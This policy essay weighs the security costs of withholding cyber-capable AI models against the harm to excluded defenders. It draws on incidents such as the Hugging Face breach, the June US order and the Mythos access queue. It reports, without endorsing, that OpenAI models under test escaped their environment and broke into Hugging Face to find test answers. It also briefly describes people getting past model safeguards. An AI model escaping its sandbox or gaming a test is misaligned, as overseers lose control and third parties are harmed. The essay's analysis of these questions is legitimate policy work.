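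In the model, controlled access is the best policy in 25.3% of settings where adversaries find substitutes slowly relative to defenders, and in 12.9% where they find them fast. Its share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% across the range of opportunistic misuse. The case for control in this model therefore depends more on how many casual attackers a release would create than on how fast a hostile state can catch up. At the baseline, where adversaries are faster than defenders, a defender-first window narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards, so faster access for adversaries is not enough to make immediate release the best policy.

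Nobody has measured λS or λD for any real group. Commey's baseline waits are more than a year, longer than any lag that AISI or Epoch AI found in 2026. But those lags end when a model is released, while Commey's waits last until a given person can use the model.

### Available is not the same as usable

Commey also ran the model with a delay between the publication of weights and their effective use. Immediate release gives defenders and sophisticated adversaries the weights on the same day, but it beats a defender-first window only when defenders put them to use sooner. The delay depends on hardware, money, skill and permission.

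Hardware is the obvious obstacle to running the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models need. Few hospitals own such a system. But the recommendation is for serving the model efficiently, and the model can run on far fewer chips. AMD (2026), which makes accelerators, loaded the 1.56-terabyte model onto eight of its high-end chips and ran it through a standard set of 1,319 school maths problems, but made no claim about speed. A patient user can therefore manage with an eighth of the recommended hardware, though that is still a very expensive machine.

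People without the hardware can pay someone else to run the model. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 the day it announced the model, eleven days before it published the weights. It charged $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. Defenders who use such a service have to send their code, including any unpatched flaws, to another company's computers. Attackers also have reason to avoid these services, which can watch and ban customers. Both therefore have reason to want their own hardware, and a well-funded criminal group is more likely to have it than a small charity.

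Licences add a smaller obstacle. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence lets anyone use the model internally for free. A business that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in twelve months, needs a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. That could leave small firms with fewer hosts to choose from, whereas attackers can ignore the licence and run the model themselves.

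The price of running a model rarely stops anyone from using it. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. These figures exclude the staff who direct the model and the work of fixing the flaws it finds, which is most of a defender's expense.

Skill probably affects how soon people get a substitute more than money does. Aspen Digital points out that many defenders have no experience of vulnerability research, so they can't judge what a model's output means. Using Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing sifted about 23,000 possible flaws in open-source projects to arrive at 1,587 confirmed serious ones, which required people with expertise. Users also need a harness, the surrounding software that lets a model run code, open files and remember earlier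 steps. The security engineer Niels Provos built one that reproduced findings like those of Mythos using ordinary commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Provos therefore had a substitute for finding flaws almost immediately, while a school district with one IT technician might have to wait a year or more, until somebody sells the harness and the model as a finished product.

An attacker needs less skill than a defender to check results, because the attacker can see whether an attack works. The defender has to work out which of a thousand warnings are real, and can't stop after finding the first real one.

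### Rules that bind only one side

Laws and employers' policies create the largest gap between attackers and excluded users. Aspen Digital reports that six of the seven best open models in early July were Chinese, so an organisation barred from using Chinese models has few open substitutes. On 20 October the US government published an order, dated 24 July, telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) notes that the order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. Agencies can ask for exceptions, but without one they cannot use DeepSeek's next model as a substitute, however well it scores.

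Employers on both sides of the Pacific make similar rules. The Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starting 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). An Alibaba engineer must wait for a permitted model to check the company's code, even if Anthropic were willing to sell access.

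Governments can also cut off the supply of substitutes. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If China stops its companies from publishing their best weights, excluded users abroad would lose the source of most of their substitutes in 2026. A Chinese state agency would lose nothing, so λD would drop while λS stayed the same. American rules can have this effect too. Peter Swire, a law professor, told Scientific American that the June limits on Anthropic's models could leave the critical infrastructure of US allies without the best defensive tools, and that the failure of major European banks would also hurt the United States.

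In late September and early October, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. American civilian agencies were by then under orders to remove DeepSeek from their systems, so the same company's technology was usable for an attacker but off limits to some defenders. Most of these agencies could use American models instead, so they lost less from the order than an organisation with no other supplier would.

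These barriers are easy to exaggerate. The same House report found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July to investigate a break-in. A technology company with good engineers and permissive lawyers may start using a substitute only weeks after a criminal group does. Public bodies, regulated firms and small organisations face the long waits, and they are also the most likely to have been excluded by a restriction based on size and reach.

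### Saxe's case that restriction mainly hampers defenders

Security practitioner Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting closed models takes little from attackers and deprives defenders of their best tools. He reasons that attackers have open-weight models only a few months behind the best, and can strip out their safety training and train them further for attack. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. The think tank CEPA similarly argues that restriction at best delays determined hackers and at worst leaves defenders behind.

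In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe makes a further argument that would hold even if attackers had no substitute. Saxe recalls that long before modern AI, hired testers broke into company after company and reached their objectives to an alarming degree. If skilled attackers can already get in when they choose, a supply of new flaws adds little to what they can do. If a shortage of flaws had been holding them back, capable AI models should have caused a surge in observed breaches, but Saxe had seen none by June. Defenders, meanwhile, are short of labour and have more known weaknesses than they can fix. AI could give each security engineer a hundred agents to find and repair weaknesses.

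In Commey's terms, Saxe claims that λS is high and that the capability is worth little to sophisticated adversaries. The second claim matters because it rules out the case in which adversaries gain more from release despite their faster substitutes. It is also less certain than the first. A bank that pays for a test usually gives the testers weeks to work on one target, while a criminal group with AI might attack hundreds at once. Aspen Digital describes an incident in July that the security firm Sysdig assessed as the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. The agent took 31 seconds to rewrite its own exploit code during the attack. The breaches in South Korea came later. These few incidents are not the surge that Saxe says would count as evidence, but the absence of a surge is weaker support for Saxe's view in December than it was in June.

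The claim that attackers avoid closed models is also doubtful. The hacker whose files reached OALABS Research relied on two closed models and got past their few refusals.

### The reply: opportunistic attackers

Saxe's argument is mostly about people who could break in anyway. Jaya Baloo, the security chief of Aisle, also opposes restriction, but gives the best argument for it in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* The danger is that a capable model, by putting years of expertise into an easy interface, would let many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Elite state hackers aren't the concern because they already have advanced capabilities. Restriction makes attacks harder and limits how many people can carry them out.

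Opportunistic attackers don't steal weights or pay for private deals, so their rate λO in Commey's formula is close to zero under restriction. Release therefore adds nearly the full q for them, whatever the date, compared with 0.50q for defenders and 0.39q for sophisticated adversaries after one year. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands. The defenders' gain then exceeds the sophisticated adversaries' gain by 0.11q. Even before counting any one-time loss, release improves security only if a unit of capability does less than about a ninth as much harm among opportunistic attackers, taken as a group, as it does among sophisticated adversaries.

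Baloo replies that defenders face the same friction. Large companies can make up for a missing tool with staff, but small firms and public bodies can't, so Baloo expects restriction to widen the gap between them. Baloo's company sells AI security tools and so has an interest in wide access, but the point about staff doesn't depend on that interest.

Saxe's own proposal partly addresses the concern about opportunistic attackers, because it would make the best closed models widely available but with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. In Commey's baseline, controlled access has a defensive reach of only 0.18, compared with 1.00 for open weights, because Commey assumes that few defenders get access. A monitored service open to most defenders would reach far more of them, and the developer could still ban customers. Whether it would stop opportunistic attackers depends on how well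 the monitoring works, and monitoring did little to stop the OALABS hacker.

The reply also has a weak point, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes only while capabilities spread through theft and private deals. In 2026 capabilities spread mainly through open weights, which anyone can use. The House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards without that expense. After such a release, λO is no longer near zero, and continuing to restrict the original model does much less to hold back opportunistic attackers.

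A small-time extortionist and a small hospital are waiting for much the same thing: a model that is cheap, works without a specialist and runs on somebody else's hardware. Their waits should end at about the same time, unless the hospital's rules forbid the model. For these two groups, the safety benefit of withholding and the harm to excluded users probably shrink roughly together. The timing differs much more between an attacking state agency, which may hardly have to wait, and a public body that is not allowed to use the substitute.

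## Which excluded users lose something that later access cannot restore?

Two museums might both wait from May to September for access to a restricted AI model. One wants to check its old booking software for flaws, which it can usually do in September instead. The other has an intruder on its network in May and can't put the problem off, so the same wait harms it far more. The organisations that wait longest therefore don't always lose the most.

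A use is time-sensitive if it loses some or all of its value when access comes later. Emergencies are the clearest example, since someone investigating a break-in needs help within hours. In a race for scientific credit or a market, a tool's value depends on whether its user finishes before somebody else. Other uses have fixed deadlines, such as a check of an election website, which is worth little after the election. Protection against an attack also has to be in place before the attack happens, but nobody knows when that will be.

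Other uses are only delayed. Suppose checking the booking software is worth 100 units to the museum, which discounts future benefits at 10% a year. The museum loses about 9 units if it waits twelve months and a little over 2 if it waits three. A firm that would have used the model to save ten hours of work each month is slightly worse off, because it never gets those hours back, but a shorter wait also reduces its loss proportionally.

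### How much a shorter wait saves

The table compares four time-sensitive losses at three lengths of wait, each as a percentage of the loss from a twelve-month wait. The shortest wait, 19 days, is about how long the US order of June 2026 kept the public from using Fable 5.

| Loss | Twelve months | Three months | 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that strike excluded users at a steady rate | 100 | 25 | 5 |
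| Sudden disruption, with half of the remaining loss falling every ten days | 100 | almost 100 | 73 |
| One deadline, five weeks away | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Protection that takes three months to put in place | 100 | 100 | 21 |

Although an emergency is all or nothing for a single victim, a wait a quarter as long leaves about a quarter as many victims without help, because break-ins happen every week across thousands of organisations. Emergencies prevent the costs and benefits of withholding from shrinking equally only if they cluster near the start, for example because many people are already in trouble when the restriction begins, or because the restriction itself interrupts their work.

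Losses from sudden disruption cluster in this way, and cutting the wait from a year to three months avoids only about 0.2% of these losses.

The loss follows a different pattern for users who need protection before an attack. Suppose a bank needs three months with the model to find and fix its flaws, and attackers and excluded users get the model on the same day. If the bank is excluded, attackers have three months to use the model against flaws it hasn't fixed. If the bank had been a vetted user from the start of a twelve-month lag, it would have finished nine months before attackers got the model. With a three-month lag, it would have finished just in time. Exclusion therefore adds three months of exposure in both cases. It adds less only when the lag is shorter than three months, because even a vetted bank would then still have unfixed flaws when attackers got the model.

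An excluded bank can be exposed for three months without anyone breaking in. It also benefits when vetted companies fix the operating systems and browsers it uses, so the calculation applies mainly to software that the bank wrote itself or that no vetted user has checked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face faced a real emergency in July 2026, when an AI agent that nobody was directing broke into its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines. From there the agent collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the incident's post-mortem, writes for SANS, a security training institute, that the break-in lasted about four days and that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

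An alert system that uses language models to sort security signals had flagged the break-in. The responders then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had done and which keys it had touched. They sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, which look the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends them. The responders switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

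Hours matter because an intruder can keep using a stolen key until someone cancels it. If the commercial models had accepted the requests a month later, it would not have helped the responders. Hugging Face did not disclose how long the refusals delayed it, or whether the intruder was still inside at the time. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders can't have tools refusing to examine malicious code during an incident. Delangue has an interest in the argument because his business depends on open models, but the commercial models did refuse the requests.

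On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been its own models. It had turned down the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to test their hacking skills. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The safeguards on commercial models stopped Hugging Face from studying an attack carried out by advanced models without the usual safeguards.

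David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, took the episode as proof that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

The refusals probably did Hugging Face little harm, because it quickly found a substitute. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking tests, but reconstructing an incident is a separate task, as Commey notes, and the model was good enough for that. It had been out for only about four weeks, so if the attack had come in May, the responders would have had to use an older open model or work through more of the log by hand. Few organisations under attack have Hugging Face's hardware or its experience of running models.

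### The June order

The June order interrupted access that people already had. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners on 9 June. It received the order by letter on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order barred foreign nationals from access, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality.

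Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The first group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). These organisations lost about two weeks of access, and the general public lost nearly 19 days. Foreign Glasswing partners lost more, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June.

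Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government on 14 June to complain that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and try out new defences. She said the order would cut this work short when the time to prepare was already running out. She also warned that a ban by nationality could split security teams, many of which depend on foreign engineers.

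The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* cites estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind. If defenders had that long to prepare, the two weeks they lost were 6% to 15% of that time. But the complaints were about lost preparation and general disruption, and nobody quoted in these accounts named a break-in that resulted from the order.

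The interruption probably did less damage than a later one would have. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers are likely to have built anything important around it, and Anthropic's older models, which were often good enough for routine work, remained available. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Other models could find the flaws described in the report, as Anthropic said at the time. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic later tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's account, though, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the partners who needed it for the hardest work had no equal substitute.

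Fable 5 was slightly less useful to customers after the order ended than before it began. To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. During ordinary coding and debugging, the filter also more often diverts harmless requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Foreign governments also drew lasting conclusions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. The Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI for the same reason. A ministry that signs a five-year contract with another supplier won't come back just because the order ended after 19 days. This loss falls mainly on American companies, and it depends more on the risk of another ban than on how long the June one lasted.

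### The queue for Mythos

Most European banks, by contrast, never had access to Mythos. On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have access because competition would otherwise be distorted (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, was more worried about security. He said German banks understood the threat but could not test which vulnerabilities the model would find (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026).

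Reuters (2026) reported on 26 April that European banks might get access to Mythos within days or weeks. In mid-May Payment Expert (2026) understood that the Glasswing group still included no institution based in Europe. *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers, 2026) reported that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access by 14 July, mainly the British arms of American lenders. The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said the week before that the big British lenders had no timeline for getting it. By mid-July JPMorgan, a Glasswing member from the start, had had access for 14 weeks. A bank that put off other security work in April because it expected Mythos within days would have made a serious mistake.

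Excluded users also spent staff time seeking access. Later access doesn't restore that time, though a shorter wait would have used less of it. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place and had only recently got one by mid-June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations had lobbied Anthropic for two months.

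Volunteer maintainers of open-source software are a harder case to judge. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that only organisations with large budgets could afford advanced security tools, so maintainers went without them. It presents Glasswing as a remedy. A maintainer outside the programme may still benefit, because a vetted user can scan the project and report the flaws. Outsiders can't do this for a bank's private code because they can't see it.

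Not every bank objected. London South East reports that Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access but it was right to limit it for now. A bank may well prefer to wait if wider access would also help its attackers.

The banks also had alternatives. OpenAI wrote to the European Commission after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Payment Expert contrasts Anthropic's closed testing with the hands-on experimentation OpenAI allowed. OpenAI also offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. A bank could use this to find many of its own flaws, but not to learn what Mythos in particular would find, which was Theurer's complaint. That gap matters only if attackers get hold of Mythos or a very similar model. This was plausible, since the Council on Foreign Relations says that unauthorised parties reportedly gained access to restricted models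 that spring.

None of these officials pointed to a break-in that Mythos would have stopped. The banks' main loss by July was a chance to prepare, and its value depended on what attackers did next. If a bank fixed a flaw before anyone attacked it, the delay did no damage. But the bank could only find that out afterwards, so in April it had good reason to treat the wait as harmful.

### Deaths from late vaccines

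Researchers have measured the harm from delay much better in medicine. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, built a model of the COVID-19 pandemic and matched it to national data from 152 countries. By the end of 2021, some countries had vaccinated more than 90% of their adults and others less than 2%. In the model, full sharing of doses between countries would have prevented more than a million deaths by then.

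That figure mixes two disadvantages, because poorer countries got fewer vaccines and got them later. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) separates the two for twenty lower-income countries. If these countries had received no more doses than they did, but as early as rich countries, between 6% and 50% of the deaths in the period would have been prevented, depending on the country. Vaccinating at rich countries' daily rates would have prevented more than half of the deaths in every country.

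We would expect the wide range for timing alone if the loss depends on what happens during the wait. Infections come in waves, so a country that gets its vaccine three months late but before its first big wave loses little, while one that gets it three weeks late but after the wave can lose thousands of people. An average length of delay would not capture this difference.

Both results come from models of a hypothetical version of the year, so they depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved. An important difference from AI is that vaccine doses were scarce in 2021, so sending one to Malawi meant not using it in Germany, whereas Anthropic can serve another customer for the price of the computing. On the other hand, vaccines can't be used to attack a hospital, as AI can, so governments had no safety reason to keep them from poorer countries.

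### What it costs to come second

Races are time-sensitive for a different reason. If two teams are close, a two-week delay in access can change who finishes first, and a year's delay may do no further harm. Shortening the delay therefore helps only if it becomes too short to change the order.

Coming second does less damage than people in a race tend to believe. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and record them in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein used these records to identify teams that had been working on the same protein and to see which team won. The losing team was less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 draft, Hill and Stein found that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

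Scientists guessed that a scooped project would receive 59% fewer citations, nearly three times the real penalty, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). The fear of being scooped also affects how they work. Teams competing for the most sought-after proteins submitted their results two months faster than teams working on less sought-after ones, and their work was significantly worse. So a researcher whose rival has Mythos may rush and produce worse work, even if they are never scooped.

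Excluded users' complaints about competition should be discounted somewhat, though perhaps less than biologists' complaints. A journal will often publish the second paper on a protein, but a company that pays outsiders to report flaws usually pays only the first person to report each one. Security firms may also lose customers to a rival that can advertise Mythos, and some of those customers will stay with the rival after everyone has the model. Axios suggested in June that vetted users might build products nobody else could match, but did not report that this had happened.

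### Postponement and emergency access

Most legitimate uses of a restricted model can probably wait, but the few that can't may account for most of what excluded users lose. Suppose 1,000 organisations are excluded for a year. Of these, 990 postpone a project and lose one unit each over the year, while the other ten have a break-in in the first week and lose 200 units each. The total loss is 990 units from postponed projects and 2,000 from break-ins. If the wait is cut from twelve months to three, the losses from postponed projects fall to about 250 units, but the losses from break-ins stay at 2,000. The total loss therefore falls by only a quarter, although the harm that withholding prevents may have fallen by three quarters.

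A developer can change this by giving people access in an emergency. If it rescues nine of the ten, the total loss is 1,190 units for a twelve-month wait and about 450 for a three-month one, a fall of 62%. Emergency access reduces the loss from exclusion at any lag, and as the lag shortens, it makes that loss shrink at a rate closer to that of the safety value.

American medicine has a long-running scheme of this kind, called expanded access. A doctor can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to give a patient a drug it has not yet approved. According to *The Interdisciplinary Stem Cell Institute’s Use of Food and Drug Administration-Expanded Access*, the patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative, and the drug must not be likely to do more harm than the disease. The FDA receives roughly 1,000 requests a year for single patients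 and approves more than 98% of them, according to *Retrospective evaluation of single patient investigational new drug (IND) requests*. Approval typically takes no more than 30 days, and *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes a separate emergency route for patients who can't wait that long.

The approval rate makes the scheme look more generous than it is. Before the FDA can approve a request, the manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, a hospital ethics board must consent and a doctor must take on the paperwork. If the manufacturer refuses, the patient may never appear in the FDA's figures. The drugs also tend to become available late. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* examined 92 expanded access programmes for drugs that later won approval. About 70% began within six months before or after the manufacturer applied for approval. On average,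 the drugs were available through the programmes for only 14% of their time in clinical development.

Even so, the scheme shows that a regulator can judge individual requests quickly and grant nearly all of them without giving up the general restriction. An AI developer would have to be much faster. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a 30-day review would have been useless. The developer would also find it harder to tell who is asking. A doctor has a licence and a patient, but an attacker can claim to be investigating a break-in and send the same malicious code that a real investigator would. Admitting an attacker would also harm people who never agreed to the risk, whereas the person most likely to suffer from a wrong FDA approval is a patient who did.

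One solution is to vet users before an emergency. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme aims to reduce refusals for defenders while still prohibiting malware and unauthorised testing. Hugging Face joined only after the July break-in, when its responders had already begun to contain the damage with open models. If it had joined in June, they might have avoided the refusals, at least from OpenAI.

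Registration in advance works for organisations that know they are likely targets, but it does less for a school that has never thought about AI until its files are locked. Lee doubts that responders should rely on permission at all: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face also said that an advantage of using GLM-5.2 was that no stolen passwords or evidence of the attack left Hugging Face's systems.

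Emergency access also does not help a bank that wants to fix its software before anyone attacks. In April the bank has no intruder to report, so it does not qualify, and by the time it does, it is too late to prevent the break-in. The only way to avoid this loss is to admit the bank early as an ordinary vetted user, but every organisation admitted early is another place from which the model could leak.

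## What does a delay achieve against attackers who can wait?

A museum loses little if it has to wait from May until September to check its booking software. A thief who has to wait just as long to break into the museum also loses little, because the delay only postpones the break-in unless the thief gives up over the summer or the museum fixes its software.

A delay can affect a planned attack in three ways. It postpones the attack if the attacker waits and then does the same damage. It makes the attacker abandon the attack if the plan doesn't survive the wait, for example because the group breaks up or the police catch someone. It weakens the attack if the target's defences improve in the meantime. Only abandoned and weakened attacks add to the safety value of withholding. Postponement has some worth, since the patients of a targeted hospital get a few more months of normal service, but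 the hospital still loses its systems in the end.

Let a be the chance that the attacker gives up during the delay, and d the share of the damage that better defences remove by the time of the attack. The delay prevents this share of the expected harm:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − d)

If a criminal group has a 10% chance of breaking up during the delay, and its target's defences improve enough to cut the damage by 20%, the delay prevents 28% of the expected harm and postpones the other 72%.

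Gangs that attack repeatedly are harder to classify. Suppose a gang has only enough staff to attack one firm a week. A three-month delay prevents about thirteen attacks, which the gang can't make up later because its staff will already be busy. Another gang might have plenty of staff but only fifty possible victims, all running the same faulty program. It can attack the same fifty firms three months later, unless they have fixed the program. Calculations that assume each month of delay prevents the same amount of harm fit the first gang much better than the second.

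### Who can wait

States can usually wait longest, because they have permanent staff and goals that last for decades. Security agencies have warned for years that foreign intelligence services copy encrypted messages they can't yet read and store them until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Better encryption protects future messages but not the stored copies. For those, a delay prevents harm only if the secrets go out of date before the copies can be read. An extra three months might protect a government's position in next month's trade talks, but it won't protect the name of an informant or a patient's genome.

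Organised criminals can often wait too, because they have other ways to make money. They can use the delay to map a company's network or buy stolen passwords, so that they can attack as soon as they get the model.

A restriction on AI models may hardly affect a determined individual planning a biological attack, because getting materials, finding somewhere to work and practising already take a long time. If the planner won't need a model's help until month eight, a four-month restriction that starts in month one doesn't delay the attack. But a longer plan gives the police more time to discover it, so if the restriction does delay the attack, each extra month raises the chance of an arrest.

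Many would-be attackers won't wait. A sacked employee who wants revenge may lose interest within days, and a bored teenager may find something else to do. Small obstacles can stop people like these even after a model's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down models that others have uploaded. A patient attacker would look for another copy, but according to the report, removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

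### Steady improvement and sudden improvement

How much a delay reduces the harm from an attack depends on how defences improve. Suppose they improve steadily, so that the expected harm from a given attack halves every year. A delay of L months then removes a share 1 − 2^(−L/12) of the harm, which is 50% for twelve months and 16% for three. The three-month delay has about 32% of the benefit of the twelve-month one. If excluded users lose the same amount each month, they lose only 25% as much, so the shorter delay has a slightly better ratio of benefit to loss. This is because the early months remove the most harm. The first month removes 5.6% of the original harm and the twelfth removes 3.0%.

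Now suppose that defences don't improve until month six, when one countermeasure removes half of the harm. A three-month delay then prevents none of the harm, although excluded users still lose a quarter of what they would lose in a twelve-month delay.

| Delay | Harm removed, steady improvement | Harm removed, countermeasure in month six | Cost to excluded users, as a share of the twelve-month cost |
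|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 0% | 25% |
| 5 months | 25% | 0% | 42% |
| 7 months | 33% | 50% | 58% |
| 12 months | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If defenders are waiting for a single countermeasure, the best delay ends just after it arrives. Suppose it arrives after six months. A five-month delay would then achieve nothing against patient attackers, while a twelve-month delay would protect no better than a seven-month one and would exclude legitimate users for five more months. A developer that expects rivals to catch up in four months would have no reason to withhold the model from patient attackers, unless it could get the countermeasure ready sooner.

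In practice, nobody knows exactly when a countermeasure will be ready. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time during the year, a three-month delay has a 25% chance of lasting until it is ready. The expected benefit is therefore a quarter of that of a twelve-month delay, so the benefit and the cost shrink by the same proportion. If the countermeasure will almost certainly take at least six months, a three-month delay is close to useless.

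Both models assume defenders are working during the delay. If they don't know about the danger, they have no reason to start, and a secret restriction delays defence as much as attack. A developer can avoid this by announcing what the model can do while withholding the model itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But an announcement may not be enough. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues that releasing models step by step helps people understand the risks and lets a wider range of defenders prepare, while a long delay followed by a big jump in public capabilities could leave society less prepared.

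The essay concludes that delaying release helps prevent misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably bad in the long term. But the near-term benefit may largely be a postponement of misuse. If a four-month restriction moves a patient attacker's plan from June to October, the risk falls in June but rises by the same amount in October. To count the June reduction as a safety gain, we would need to know what will have improved by October. Commey similarly recommends that anyone who claims restriction buys time should state what protection can be deployed and on what schedule.

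### Cyber defence and biological defence

Much of cyber defence resembles the steady model, because it consists of thousands of separate fixes. A company can often write a fix in days and send it to customers online, so even a delay as short as Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3 can be useful. But a power station may need years to replace an old control system that can't be patched, so a four-month delay doesn't help protect that system.

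Biological defences take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines were first approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, far faster than any earlier vaccine. Nobody can design a vaccine against an engineered virus before knowing what the virus is, so most of that work begins after the attack, however long the AI model was withheld. During the delay, governments can only strengthen general defences, such as disease surveillance, stocks of masks and drugs, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

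Another general defence is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists AI help with evading this screening among the threats that deserve attention soonest. It also lists benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, because someone could use them to assemble a dangerous sequence from fragments. Strengthening these checks by law is slow. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the introduction of a bipartisan biosecurity bill in the US Senate on 4 February as the period's most significant policy development. Even a popular bill has to pass both houses, and an agency then usually has to write detailed rules before companies change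 what they do.

Open models probably catch up in biology much sooner than that. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on troubleshooting and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that test, open models lagged so little that restricting the closed model would have gained almost no time.

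More recent estimates are a little longer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, puts closed models around four months ahead of open ones. This appears to be a figure for general capability. It matches Epoch AI's estimate, but *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) warns that Epoch's estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

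Open models are approaching a high level of capability. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on 322 questions about practical virology in April 2026, the model outscored every human expert who had taken the test. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes physical execution as a barrier between AI advice and a working experiment, but warns that automated laboratories could lower it. The lag on written tests may therefore be shorter than the lag in what a would-be attacker can do.

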